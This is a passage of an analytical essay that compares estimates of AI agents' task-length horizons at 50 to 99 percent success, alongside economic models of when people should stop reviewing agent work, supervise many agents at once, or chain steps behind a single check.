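Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a model that gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the average for its length. An 80 percent horizon can mean two things in this model. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

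For example, suppose three tasks have the same length, and the agent has an 80 percent chance of success on the middle one, or odds of 4 to 1. If the odds are 20 times better on the easy task and 20 times worse on the hard one, the chances are 99, 80 and 17 percent, which average 65. The average is below 80 because the easy task is only 19 points above the middle one, while the hard task is 63 points below it. If the middle task has a 50 percent chance instead, the chances are 95, 50 and 5 percent, which average exactly 50. The two definitions therefore agree at 50 percent, but the marginal horizon is shorter at 80.

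Moss claimed that METR's 80 percent figures were roughly typical horizons and so overstated what agents can do by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. He argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, which is true for anyone who has to delegate a task without knowing how hard it will be for the agent.

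Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task near a given length, whether easy or hard, and does not calculate an average difficulty. For what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal horizon was 5 minutes. Kwa expected a better model to raise the marginal horizon above METR's figure, because errors in the human times lower METR's figure.

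Barry had built a similar model. He agreed that the marginal definition was right, but his 80 percent horizons for the best recent agents were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had completion times from humans. Moss's model treats a bad estimate of a task's length as a real difference in difficulty, which widens the scatter and shortens the marginal horizon.

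Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's figures typical horizons. He didn't accept that they were marginal either, since METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty, and thought they might be something else. He stood by his own marginal figures, provided METR's human times are correct, but added that estimates at 80 percent success currently depend mostly on the modeller's prior assumptions.

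Kwa and Barry seem to be right about what METR's curve estimates. A curve fitted directly to the pass rate at each task length already averages over difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also define a horizon as a property of tasks drawn at random from those of a given length, and they treat METR's curve as one way of estimating it. The claim of a general tenfold overstatement therefore lacks support. But three competent analyses of nearly the same data give 80 percent horizons from about an eighth of METR's figure to twice it, so the exact number of minutes isn't reliable.

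### Using human success rates as the threshold

People fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes to replace the fixed threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers at each length. An agent's horizon is then the length at which its curve crosses theirs. If A stands for the agent and H for the humans, this happens where

log t = (b_A log h_A − b_H log h_H) / (b_A − b_H)

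METR's testers had a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. But their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they did better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. This crossover length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Its curve was almost exactly as flat as the human one, so b_A − b_H was close to zero and the two curves crossed far beyond the length of any real task. The proposal warns against taking this number literally. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent that the human curve predicts, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. Although its original estimate was a billion times longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's,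 it would then rank below that model, whose horizon would be 39.4 minutes.

The human data are therefore the weak point. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR doesn't think its testers had strong enough incentives to finish long tasks, and Kwa says the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. How often contractors give up on an eight-hour task is a poor guide to how often a researcher would fail at an experiment that a paper depends on.

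The principle behind the proposal is still sound for delegation, because researchers also make errors when they do the work themselves. To account for those errors, a research group would need to know how often its members fail at the group's own tasks.

### Which horizon forecasters use

The AI Futures Project used METR's 80 percent horizon in its *AI 2027* forecast. When GPT-5 came out with an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a reader of tdo's post pointed out that the scenario's faster curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and took the gap as strong evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added that December, reached only 27 minutes. But if Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is right, an agent reached four hours in early 2026, only months after the curve did.

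Naam also uses 80 percent when he compares METR's results with success rates AI companies have published for tasks in their own work. He puts the 80 percent horizon on such tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap may come from measuring task length differently, since METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. The rest is probably because real work is messier.

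The choice of threshold affects what to delegate today more than it affects forecast dates. In Moss's model, switching from the typical to the much stricter marginal definition delays the date when agents reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the trend. Assumptions about that shape can matter far more. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing how quickly successive doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

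## Estimating reliability at 90 and 99 percent

METR has too few tasks to measure success rates much above 80 percent with any confidence, yet differences in that range matter a lot to someone delegating work, especially when checking takes little effort or missed errors do serious damage. Estimating an agent's 90 or 99 percent horizon, the task length beyond which its success rate drops below that level, requires choosing a curve, fitting it to existing results, and extending it. The choice of curve can change the 99 percent horizon from minutes to seconds.

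### A constant chance of failing

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest such curve. It comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord assumed that the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is constant throughout the task. Each stretch is measured by the time a skilled person would need for it.

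An agent that has a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task then has a 25 percent chance of completing a 16-hour one, because it has to get through eight hours' worth of work twice. The 50 percent horizon h acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

and solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

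horizon at success rate p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80 percent horizon is about 1/3 of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about 1/7, and the 99 percent horizon about 1/70. The paper also lists 1/70 for 99.9 percent, but the formula gives about 1/700. At such high success rates, the chance of failure is almost proportional to the length of the task, so reducing the failure rate to a tenth requires a task about a tenth as long.

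One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole task. It would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes. Ord drew the constant-hazard curve over the results of six agents from METR's original study and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number rather than two.

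Measurements give mixed support to the prediction that the 80 percent horizon is a third of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which is fairly close. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people from how well AI models do on them, found an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about two hours, almost exactly a third. But METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give about a tenth. Even a ratio of exactly a third would not determine the 99 percent horizon, because a log-logistic curve with that ratio puts it at 1/38 of the 50 percent horizon instead of the predicted 1/70.

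METR's human testers did not fit the constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict 6 percent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent.

### A chance of failing that changes during the task

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. It can be written as

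S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The number k is called the shape. The horizon at success rate p becomes h × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k). If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. They changed little from older models to newer ones, which improved because their hazard rates were lower at every point in a task. These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded by the low values of k and not by the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He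 gives typical values of k of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

With a lower k and the same 50 percent horizon, an agent does better on tasks much longer than that horizon and worse on much shorter ones. Someone who needs 99 percent reliability therefore has to choose shorter tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply.

The 99 percent horizon depends heavily on k. Zhao quotes Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the 99 percent horizon is 37 seconds at k = 0.6 and 6.5 minutes at k = 0.9. At the human value of 0.37, it is about half a second, which is implausibly short for a professional who completes half of all 12-hour tasks. A likely explanation is that METR's testers sometimes gave up or failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the curve extends the effect of those failures to very short tasks.

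### What the curves give for a 12-hour horizon

The table shows what each formula gives for a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. The log-logistic calculations use two values of the slope b that Zhao estimated, one for GPT-5 on METR's older suite and one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the newer suite.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
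| Constant hazard rate | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Log-logistic, b = 1.11 (GPT-5) | 3.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 11 minutes |
| Log-logistic, b = 0.61 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.2 hours | 19 minutes | 22 seconds |

The 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of about 3, and the 99 percent horizons by a factor of about 30. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure. The table shows about the same gap between the Weibull curve and the steeper log-logistic one. But with Claude Opus 4.6's slope, the log-logistic horizon is shorter than the Weibull one, so a factor of 20 can't hold for every agent.

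The two curves can be compared more fairly by fitting both to the same agent, as Barry did for Claude Opus 4.6 in his note for METR. His published horizons at 50 and 80 percent imply 99 percent horizons of about 8 seconds for the Weibull curve and 19 seconds for the log-logistic. His correction for errors in the human times raises these implied horizons to about 41 and 71 seconds. For this agent, the correction changes the estimates more than the choice of curve does.

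An agent's estimated 99 percent horizon can fall even when its estimated 50 percent horizon rises. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 121 minutes on METR's older suite to 241 minutes on the newer one. The slopes from the same fits imply that its 99 percent horizon fell from nearly two minutes to 44 seconds. The agent was the same, so the changes come from the tasks and the fitting.

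The data give little reason to prefer either curve. According to Ord, Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better. Barry found that the two curves predicted results on unfamiliar groups of tasks about equally well. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

All these formulas also assume that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter, but agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks. Barry tried a version of the log-logistic curve capped at 99.5 percent, a limit based loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Applying the same cap to the constant-hazard example would halve the 99 percent horizon, from ten minutes to five, and eliminate the 99.9 percent horizon. Horizons at 99 percent and above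 may therefore depend more on how often an agent fails at trivial tasks than on how it handles long ones.

### Why a falling curve doesn't show how agents fail

Hamilton's result seems to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao argues that the data can't support this, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks, and long tasks differ from short ones in ways besides length. Ord's first paper had raised the possibility in a footnote.

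Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. An agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. The hazard rate is constant within every task.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

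The agent loses a fifth of its successes when task length goes from one hour to two, but less than 5 percent when it goes from eight hours to nine. The hazard rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce any log-logistic curve with b at or below 1, meaning any curve whose 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. A mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates can reproduce the same curve. The k fitted to all tasks together is only a lower limit on the k within each task, so Hamilton's 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard rate within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, which would have looked like a strong decline in the hazard rate.

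A researcher who can tell the two kinds of task apart can delegate longer tasks at the same reliability by choosing easy ones. In the example, the 99 percent horizon is about 1 minute 40 seconds for a task chosen at random, but 14 minutes for an easy task. Knowing which tasks suit the agent may therefore extend the 99 percent horizon more than several months of progress in the underlying models would.

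### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice can help distinguish between these explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as in a single run at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, two runs at a one-hour task both succeed 58 percent of the time, which matches the success rate of single runs at two-hour tasks.

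If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so an agent is more likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task than once at a two-hour task. Two successes are then as likely as one success at a task less than twice as long, or more than twice as long if the hazard rate falls instead.

Zhao estimated this multiple from METR's published runs. Using only pairs of runs from different batches, Zhao put it between 1.2 and 1.35 for the five leading models in the older release. All five 95 percent confidence intervals were entirely below 2, which points to a rising hazard rate. In the newer release, only five of the ten leading models had enough such pairs. Their estimates were between 1.4 and 1.6, and three of the five intervals were entirely below 2. No model's interval was entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so none showed a clearly falling hazard rate.

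The result agrees with the finding that repeated runs usually end the same way, which moves the multiple towards 1. But runs could also end the same way without an agent's mistakes building up over time, because the agent might lack a skill that some tasks need.

Zhao's conclusion about rising hazard rates depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Success falls with human time along a log-logistic curve.
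- The spread of difficulty is the same among short and long tasks.
- Runs of a task from different batches are independent of each other, apart from sharing that task's difficulty.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun, and which runs to exclude, did not depend on whether the agent succeeded.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is probably the hardest to accept, since an eight-hour task may need ideas that no one-hour task needs. Without it, the results mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. The estimates also depend on METR's human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models in the newer release had an interval entirely below 2. Three of the five in the older release still did, but the two releases share 155 tasks, so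 they are not independent tests.

Direct evidence would have to come from testing agents on the same task at several lengths, or from scoring each step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) scored each step for agents that make business decisions, and reports that the hazard rate accelerates within a run. Yet its projected success rate for whole tasks falls slowly, from 42 percent at 8 steps to 24 percent at 100. A constant failure rate that gave 42 percent success at 8 steps would give about 0.002 percent at 100. The projections presumably average over cases with very different failure rates, which would make the overall decline look gentler than the decline within any one run.

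The evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks is therefore weak, and there is some evidence that it rises. If failures become more likely as the agent goes on, a researcher who can check a long attempt only once should probably do so after the halfway point. But this evidence doesn't show which curve gives the right 99 percent horizon, because different hazard rates within tasks can produce exactly the same curve.

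### How far high reliability lags behind 50 percent

If a curve keeps its shape while the 50 percent horizon doubles, every other horizon doubles too. Under a constant hazard rate, the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon. Since 69 is about 2^6.1, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50 percent horizon does.

Ord converted these lags into time using METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling. More recent growth has been faster, and Moss estimates 4.3 months per doubling, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The table uses doubling times of seven and four months and also includes the lag for a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

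| Success rate | Doublings, constant hazard | Lag at 7 months | Lag at 4 months | Doublings, Weibull | Lag at 7 months | Lag at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months | 2.7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 11 months | 4.5 | 32 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 24 months | 10.2 | 71 months | 41 months |

Under a constant hazard rate, each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability, takes another 3.3 doublings, or nearly two years at the slower pace and a little over one year at the faster pace.

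The conversion assumes that the doubling time stays constant. This is a strong assumption for the 99 percent lag. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is 12 hours now, it has to reach about 830 hours before the 99 percent horizon reaches 12 hours. That is about five months of full-time work for a person, while the longest task in the suite used for these curves takes 30 hours.

The curve also has to keep its shape. Hamilton found little change in k over the years, but in the newer release Zhao found flatter log-logistic curves for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex than for earlier leading models. With Claude Opus 4.6's slope, the 99 percent horizon lags by almost 11 doublings. If the flattening is real, high reliability is falling further behind, but the flattening may instead result from the lack of longer tasks and a few failures on easy ones. A fixed rate of failure on trivial tasks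 would be worse still, because it would cap the success rate no matter how many times the horizon doubled.

### From doublings to time saved

The next table uses the same formulas to show how success on a task of fixed length changes each time the agent's 50 percent horizon doubles, starting with a task that the agent completes half the time. The speedups assume one attempt, a full redo after each failure, no missed errors and c = 0.05.

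| Doublings | Success, constant hazard | Speedup | Success, Weibull with k = 0.6 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 71% | 2.9 | 63% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 84% | 4.8 | 74% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 92% | 7.5 | 82% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 96% | 10.8 | 88% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 98% | 14.0 | 92% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 99% | 16.5 | 94% | 9.5 |

Under a constant hazard rate, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate once success is high. At four months per doubling, the agent would go from 50 to 92 percent success on this task in a year, and the speedup would quadruple. With the Weibull curve, the same improvement would take 20 months. The curves therefore differ much less in this range than at 99 percent, and a researcher who reviews every result may not need to decide between them. The difference matters even less with c = 0.27, where the speedup after three doublings is 2.8 under a constant hazard rate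 and 2.2 under the Weibull curve.

These speedups may be too optimistic because they hold constant the time spent checking and the work needed after a failure. Kwa warned in his January 2026 note for METR that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to resolve.

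## Whether gains jump once agents run unsupervised

As long as a person reviews every attempt, the speedup can't exceed 1/c, where c is the time checking takes as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. When c is 0.27, the limit is 3.7. Larger gains require running agents unsupervised, which means using their results without a person reviewing each attempt. Whether output would jump at that point depends on when it makes sense to stop reviewing, and on what people and agents can do once nobody has to review each attempt.

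### When review stops paying

With review, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)(d + (1 − d)L), the formula for missed errors. Without review, every failure costs L, so the expected time is (1 − p)L. Review lowers the average cost of a failure from L to d + (1 − d)L, a saving of d(L − 1), and it costs c on every attempt. It therefore stops paying when

1 − p < c / (d(L − 1))

With c = 0.27, d = 0.8 and L = 5, the right-hand side is 0.27/3.2, or 0.084, so the researcher should stop reviewing once the agent succeeds more than about 92 percent of the time. If a missed error wastes 50 times as much time as the task takes, the threshold is about 99.3 percent. Both thresholds are calculated from assumed values of d and L, not measured.

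| Cost of a missed error (L) | Stop reviewing above, c = 0.27 | Stop reviewing above, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The success rate at which research can go unreviewed therefore varies by task. A plot for an internal meeting might have an L of 2, while an ablation that decides a month of experiments could have an L of 40. If L is 1 or less, review never saves time, because a missed error wastes no more time than redoing the task would take.

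Quick review raises the threshold because a check that takes little time is worth doing even when errors are rare. Poor review lowers the threshold, even though the agent is no more trustworthy. If reviewers notice only 20 percent of failures, the threshold for L = 5 falls from 92 to 66 percent. If review finds nothing at all, the only alternative to unreviewed delegation is working by hand, so delegation saves time when (1 − p)L is below 1. At L = 50 this requires a success rate above 98 percent, which happens to match Kwa's figure for tasks that are very hard to verify or depend heavily on reliability.

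The researcher has to write instructions either way, so of the earlier split of c into 0.05 for instructions and 0.22 for review, only the 0.22 counts towards the threshold. This raises the threshold from 92 to 93 percent for L = 5.

### A bend in the total

The next table uses that split, with d = 0.8 and L = 5 as before. Times are fractions of the time the task takes by hand.

| Success rate | Human time with review | Human time without review | Speedup from the better choice |
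|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 93% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 98% | 0.31 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

When the researcher stops reviewing at the threshold, review time falls from 0.22 of the original time to zero, but time spent on failures rises from 0.12 to 0.34, so the total doesn't change. Beyond the threshold, each further percentage point of success saves 0.05 of the original time without review, compared with 0.018 with it. The speedup therefore climbs from 2.5 at 93 percent success to 10 at 99 percent, whereas with review it would reach only 3.5. If a group changed agents once a year, a climb this steep could look like a jump.

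The group's total time can jump, however, if other people deal with the missed errors. Suppose a missed error takes up twice as much of the researcher's time as doing the task by hand, but 20 times as much of the whole group's time. Researchers who counted only their own time would stop reviewing at a success rate of about 73 percent. If the agent then improved from 70 to 75 percent, their own time per task would fall from 0.63 to 0.55 times what the task takes by hand, but the group's would rise from 1.7 to 5.05 times. The group would have spent less time working by hand in both cases, and it loses almost six times as much time with the better agent.

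Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where a worker decides how to use AI and an institution bears much of the damage from errors. More capable AI can make workers who are bad at checking less valuable to the institution, because these workers now find it worthwhile to delegate without checking. Paying workers for checking reduces the problem in the model, provided the institution can observe how much they check.

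### Abrupt changes in how people work

Huang and colleagues prove that the worker in their model always chooses one of three options: doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, or delegating it without checking. The choice depends on how well the worker checks and how quickly the worker can do the task alone. A small improvement in the AI, or a small difference in checking ability, can make someone switch abruptly from working by hand to delegating everything.

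These are jumps in behaviour. At the point where a worker switches from working by hand to delegating, both options benefit the worker equally, so the worker's benefit changes smoothly. The institution's benefit can change suddenly because it loses a different amount from errors than the worker does.

In the basic version of the model, checking shrinks gradually to nothing as it becomes less worthwhile, because a reviewer finds the most errors in the first few minutes, so those minutes are the last to lose their value. Checking stops abruptly only in variants where a brief check finds almost nothing or where getting started takes a lot of effort. Reviewing research is probably closer to those variants, since a reviewer has to understand the code before noticing what is wrong with it. Similarly, Lijo's AI reviewer usually checked either everything or nothing.

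Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate the model's parameters from real data, using records of one clinician reading 38 X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 possible diagnoses in 44.7 percent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent. From these results and the recorded times, they infer that checking took 62 percent as long as reading an X-ray without the AI and caught 9 percent of the AI's errors. By the formula above, such checking would be worthwhile only if L were above about 11.5. But the difference between 36.8 and 39.5 percent is a single case out of 38, so the 9 percent estimate is close to a guess.

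### One person, many agents

Dropping review could raise output by letting one person run far more agents. In an eight-hour day, a person can handle 8 tasks that each need an hour of attention, or 160 that each need three minutes.

Those numbers hold only if nothing goes wrong. The next table accounts for failures on tasks that take four hours by hand, so a researcher without agents finishes two a day. It uses three minutes of instructions per task, 57 minutes of review if there is any, d = 0.8 and L = 5.

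| Success rate | Tasks a day with review | Tasks a day without review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 7.9 | 114 |
| 100% | 8 | 160 |

At 99 percent success, 160 unreviewed tasks would contain 1.6 errors on average. Each error takes 20 hours to deal with, so a day of delegating creates 32 hours of extra work. This limits the researcher to an average of 32 tasks a day. Output still more than quadruples between 95 and 99 percent success, and more than triples between 99 and 99.9 percent.

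Research on robots offers some evidence about how many machines one person can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a standard formula for this number, known as fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Together they determine fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can supervise at once. If an agent works for four hours between one-hour reviews, the fan-out is 5. If each review takes three minutes instead, the fan-out is 81.

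In practice the number varies widely with the work:

- An early experiment with simulated search robots found little benefit beyond about 8 robots per person, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), whose own tests included tasks with no such limit. Other work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* found a range of 8 to 12.
- Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or roughly 43 cars each. This is the company's own figure, and some of the cars are presumably parked. An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised driverless car companies for a lack of transparency about their remote operators.
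- In military field tests, one person commanded more than 100 ground and air robots. Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds* explains that the commander didn't steer individual vehicles but chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, like a quarterback. The commander's estimated workload often passed the threshold for overload, though the missions succeeded.

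The large numbers come from machines that rarely need help or that receive commands as a group. A researcher could command agents as a group by giving one instruction to a hundred agents that run the same experiment with different settings, but this wouldn't work for a hundred unrelated questions.

Regaining context also takes longer in research than in piloting drones. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone pilots, used fan-out to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 drones and allowed five seconds for a pilot to take in a drone's situation before steering it by hand. A researcher returning to a half-finished experiment might need ten minutes.

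Averages can also hide the moments when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help a single robot learning tasks such as handling a test tube. It estimated that ten such robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. At those rates, it would take about 32 robots to keep the operator fully busy on the most demanding task and 118 on the least. But the paper warns that average load does not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long a robot may wait.

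By a standard result from queueing theory, if finished attempts arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an hour, an attempt waits an average of one hour for a reviewer who is busy half the time, four hours for one who is busy 80 percent of the time, and nine hours for one who is busy 90 percent of the time. Unlike a drone, a finished experiment can usually wait that long, unless the next experiment depends on it.

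A crowded queue may also tempt people to skip review before the agents are reliable enough. When Huang and colleagues limited workers' time, some who would otherwise have done the task by hand delegated it without checking, and the quality of their work fell.

### Working through the night

Agents that don't have to wait for a person can also use nights and weekends. Suppose each run takes four hours, and a researcher who works from nine to five on weekdays must approve each run before the next can start. The agent finishes two runs during the day and one in the evening, then waits until morning, which makes 15 runs a week. Without waiting it could do 42, or 2.8 times as many. For one-hour runs the factor is 3.7, and it cannot exceed 4.2, the ratio of the 168 hours in a week to the researcher's 40 working hours.

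This gain would arrive fairly suddenly, because approval is either necessary or not. But it applies only when each run depends on the one before, since a researcher with independent tasks can start a dozen agents in the evening and review them all in the morning. Running agents overnight finishes the work sooner but doesn't reduce the human time per task, and a mistake in the first run could make every later run worthless.

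### Chains of steps with one check at the end

A research project is a sequence of steps, such as preparing data, writing code, training models and analysing the results. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 90 percent of the time, and failures are independent, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, all ten succeed 90 percent of the time. Reliability per step therefore determines whether a person can let the agent work through the middle of a project without reviewing it.

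*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. A worker can do each step by hand, give it to AI and check it, or include it in a chain, where the AI does several steps in a row and the worker checks only the last. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time for a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

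In one of their examples, the AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. By hand, the steps take 25, 6 and 8 units of time. Judged one at a time, only the third is worth giving to the AI, because checking the first takes as long as doing it and the AI fails too often at the second. The work then takes 35.4 units of human time. If the AI does all three steps in a chain, the worker checks only the last one, which takes 4 units. The chain succeeds just 26 percent of the time, but human time still falls to 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, less than half the previous total.

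Agents don't always need to be very reliable to run steps unsupervised, as long as a quick check at the end catches errors from every earlier step and failures don't repeat when the AI tries again. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. They note that their argument also holds if longer chains take somewhat longer to check, provided the extra time is less than the added step would take by itself.

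This assumption matters in a ten-step project where each step takes one hour by hand and 0.27 hours to check. If the check at the end covers only the final step, it takes 0.27 hours. If it takes as long as checking all ten steps, that is 2.7 hours.

| Success per step | Whole chain succeeds | Check every step | One check of 0.27 hours | One check of 2.7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
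| 90% | 35% | 3.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 95% | 60% | 2.8 hours | 0.45 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 99% | 90% | 2.7 hours | 0.3 hours | 3.0 hours |

With the short check, chaining beats checking every step once the agent succeeds at each step more than about 77 percent of the time, but with the long check it never does. Running a good set of tests on a program is close to the short check. Checking an experimental result is often closer to the long one, because data leakage in the second step doesn't show in the final number, and finding it means going back through the code.

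Demirer and colleagues also derive that human time falls smoothly as AI improves, for any fixed arrangement of the work. At certain levels of AI quality, a different arrangement becomes better, and each improvement after the switch saves more time than it did just before. In their two-step example, where quality runs from 0 to 1, the worker uses no AI below 0.5, gives it only the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains both steps above that.

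Their formulas give a human time of 14 units at a quality of 0.5, 10.3 at the second threshold, and 4 at a quality of 1, so nearly two thirds of the saving comes from the last 8 percent of the scale. Human time does not jump at the threshold, but it starts falling almost 30 times faster there. This supports the intuition behind a sudden gain better than the simple review threshold does, where the rate only about triples. The size of the change is specific to the example, in which one step is 11 times as difficult for the AI as the other.

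Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result with a different model. The qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so one bad task spoils the product, as a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes whether those are worth automating. A firm may therefore automate several tasks at once even though the machines improved gradually.

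The order of the steps also affects how much work AI saves. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, using AI saves nothing, and the work takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 units. In machine learning research, a person may have to decide after each experiment what to run next. That would break the work into short chains, even if an agent could run every experiment by itself.

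Demirer and colleagues found patterns like these in data on how people use AI at work. Steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring steps. AI does a smaller share of the steps in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. The data cover ordinary occupations and business processes rather than research, and they show an association at one stage of adoption, not a jump over time.

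### The cost of any intervention at all

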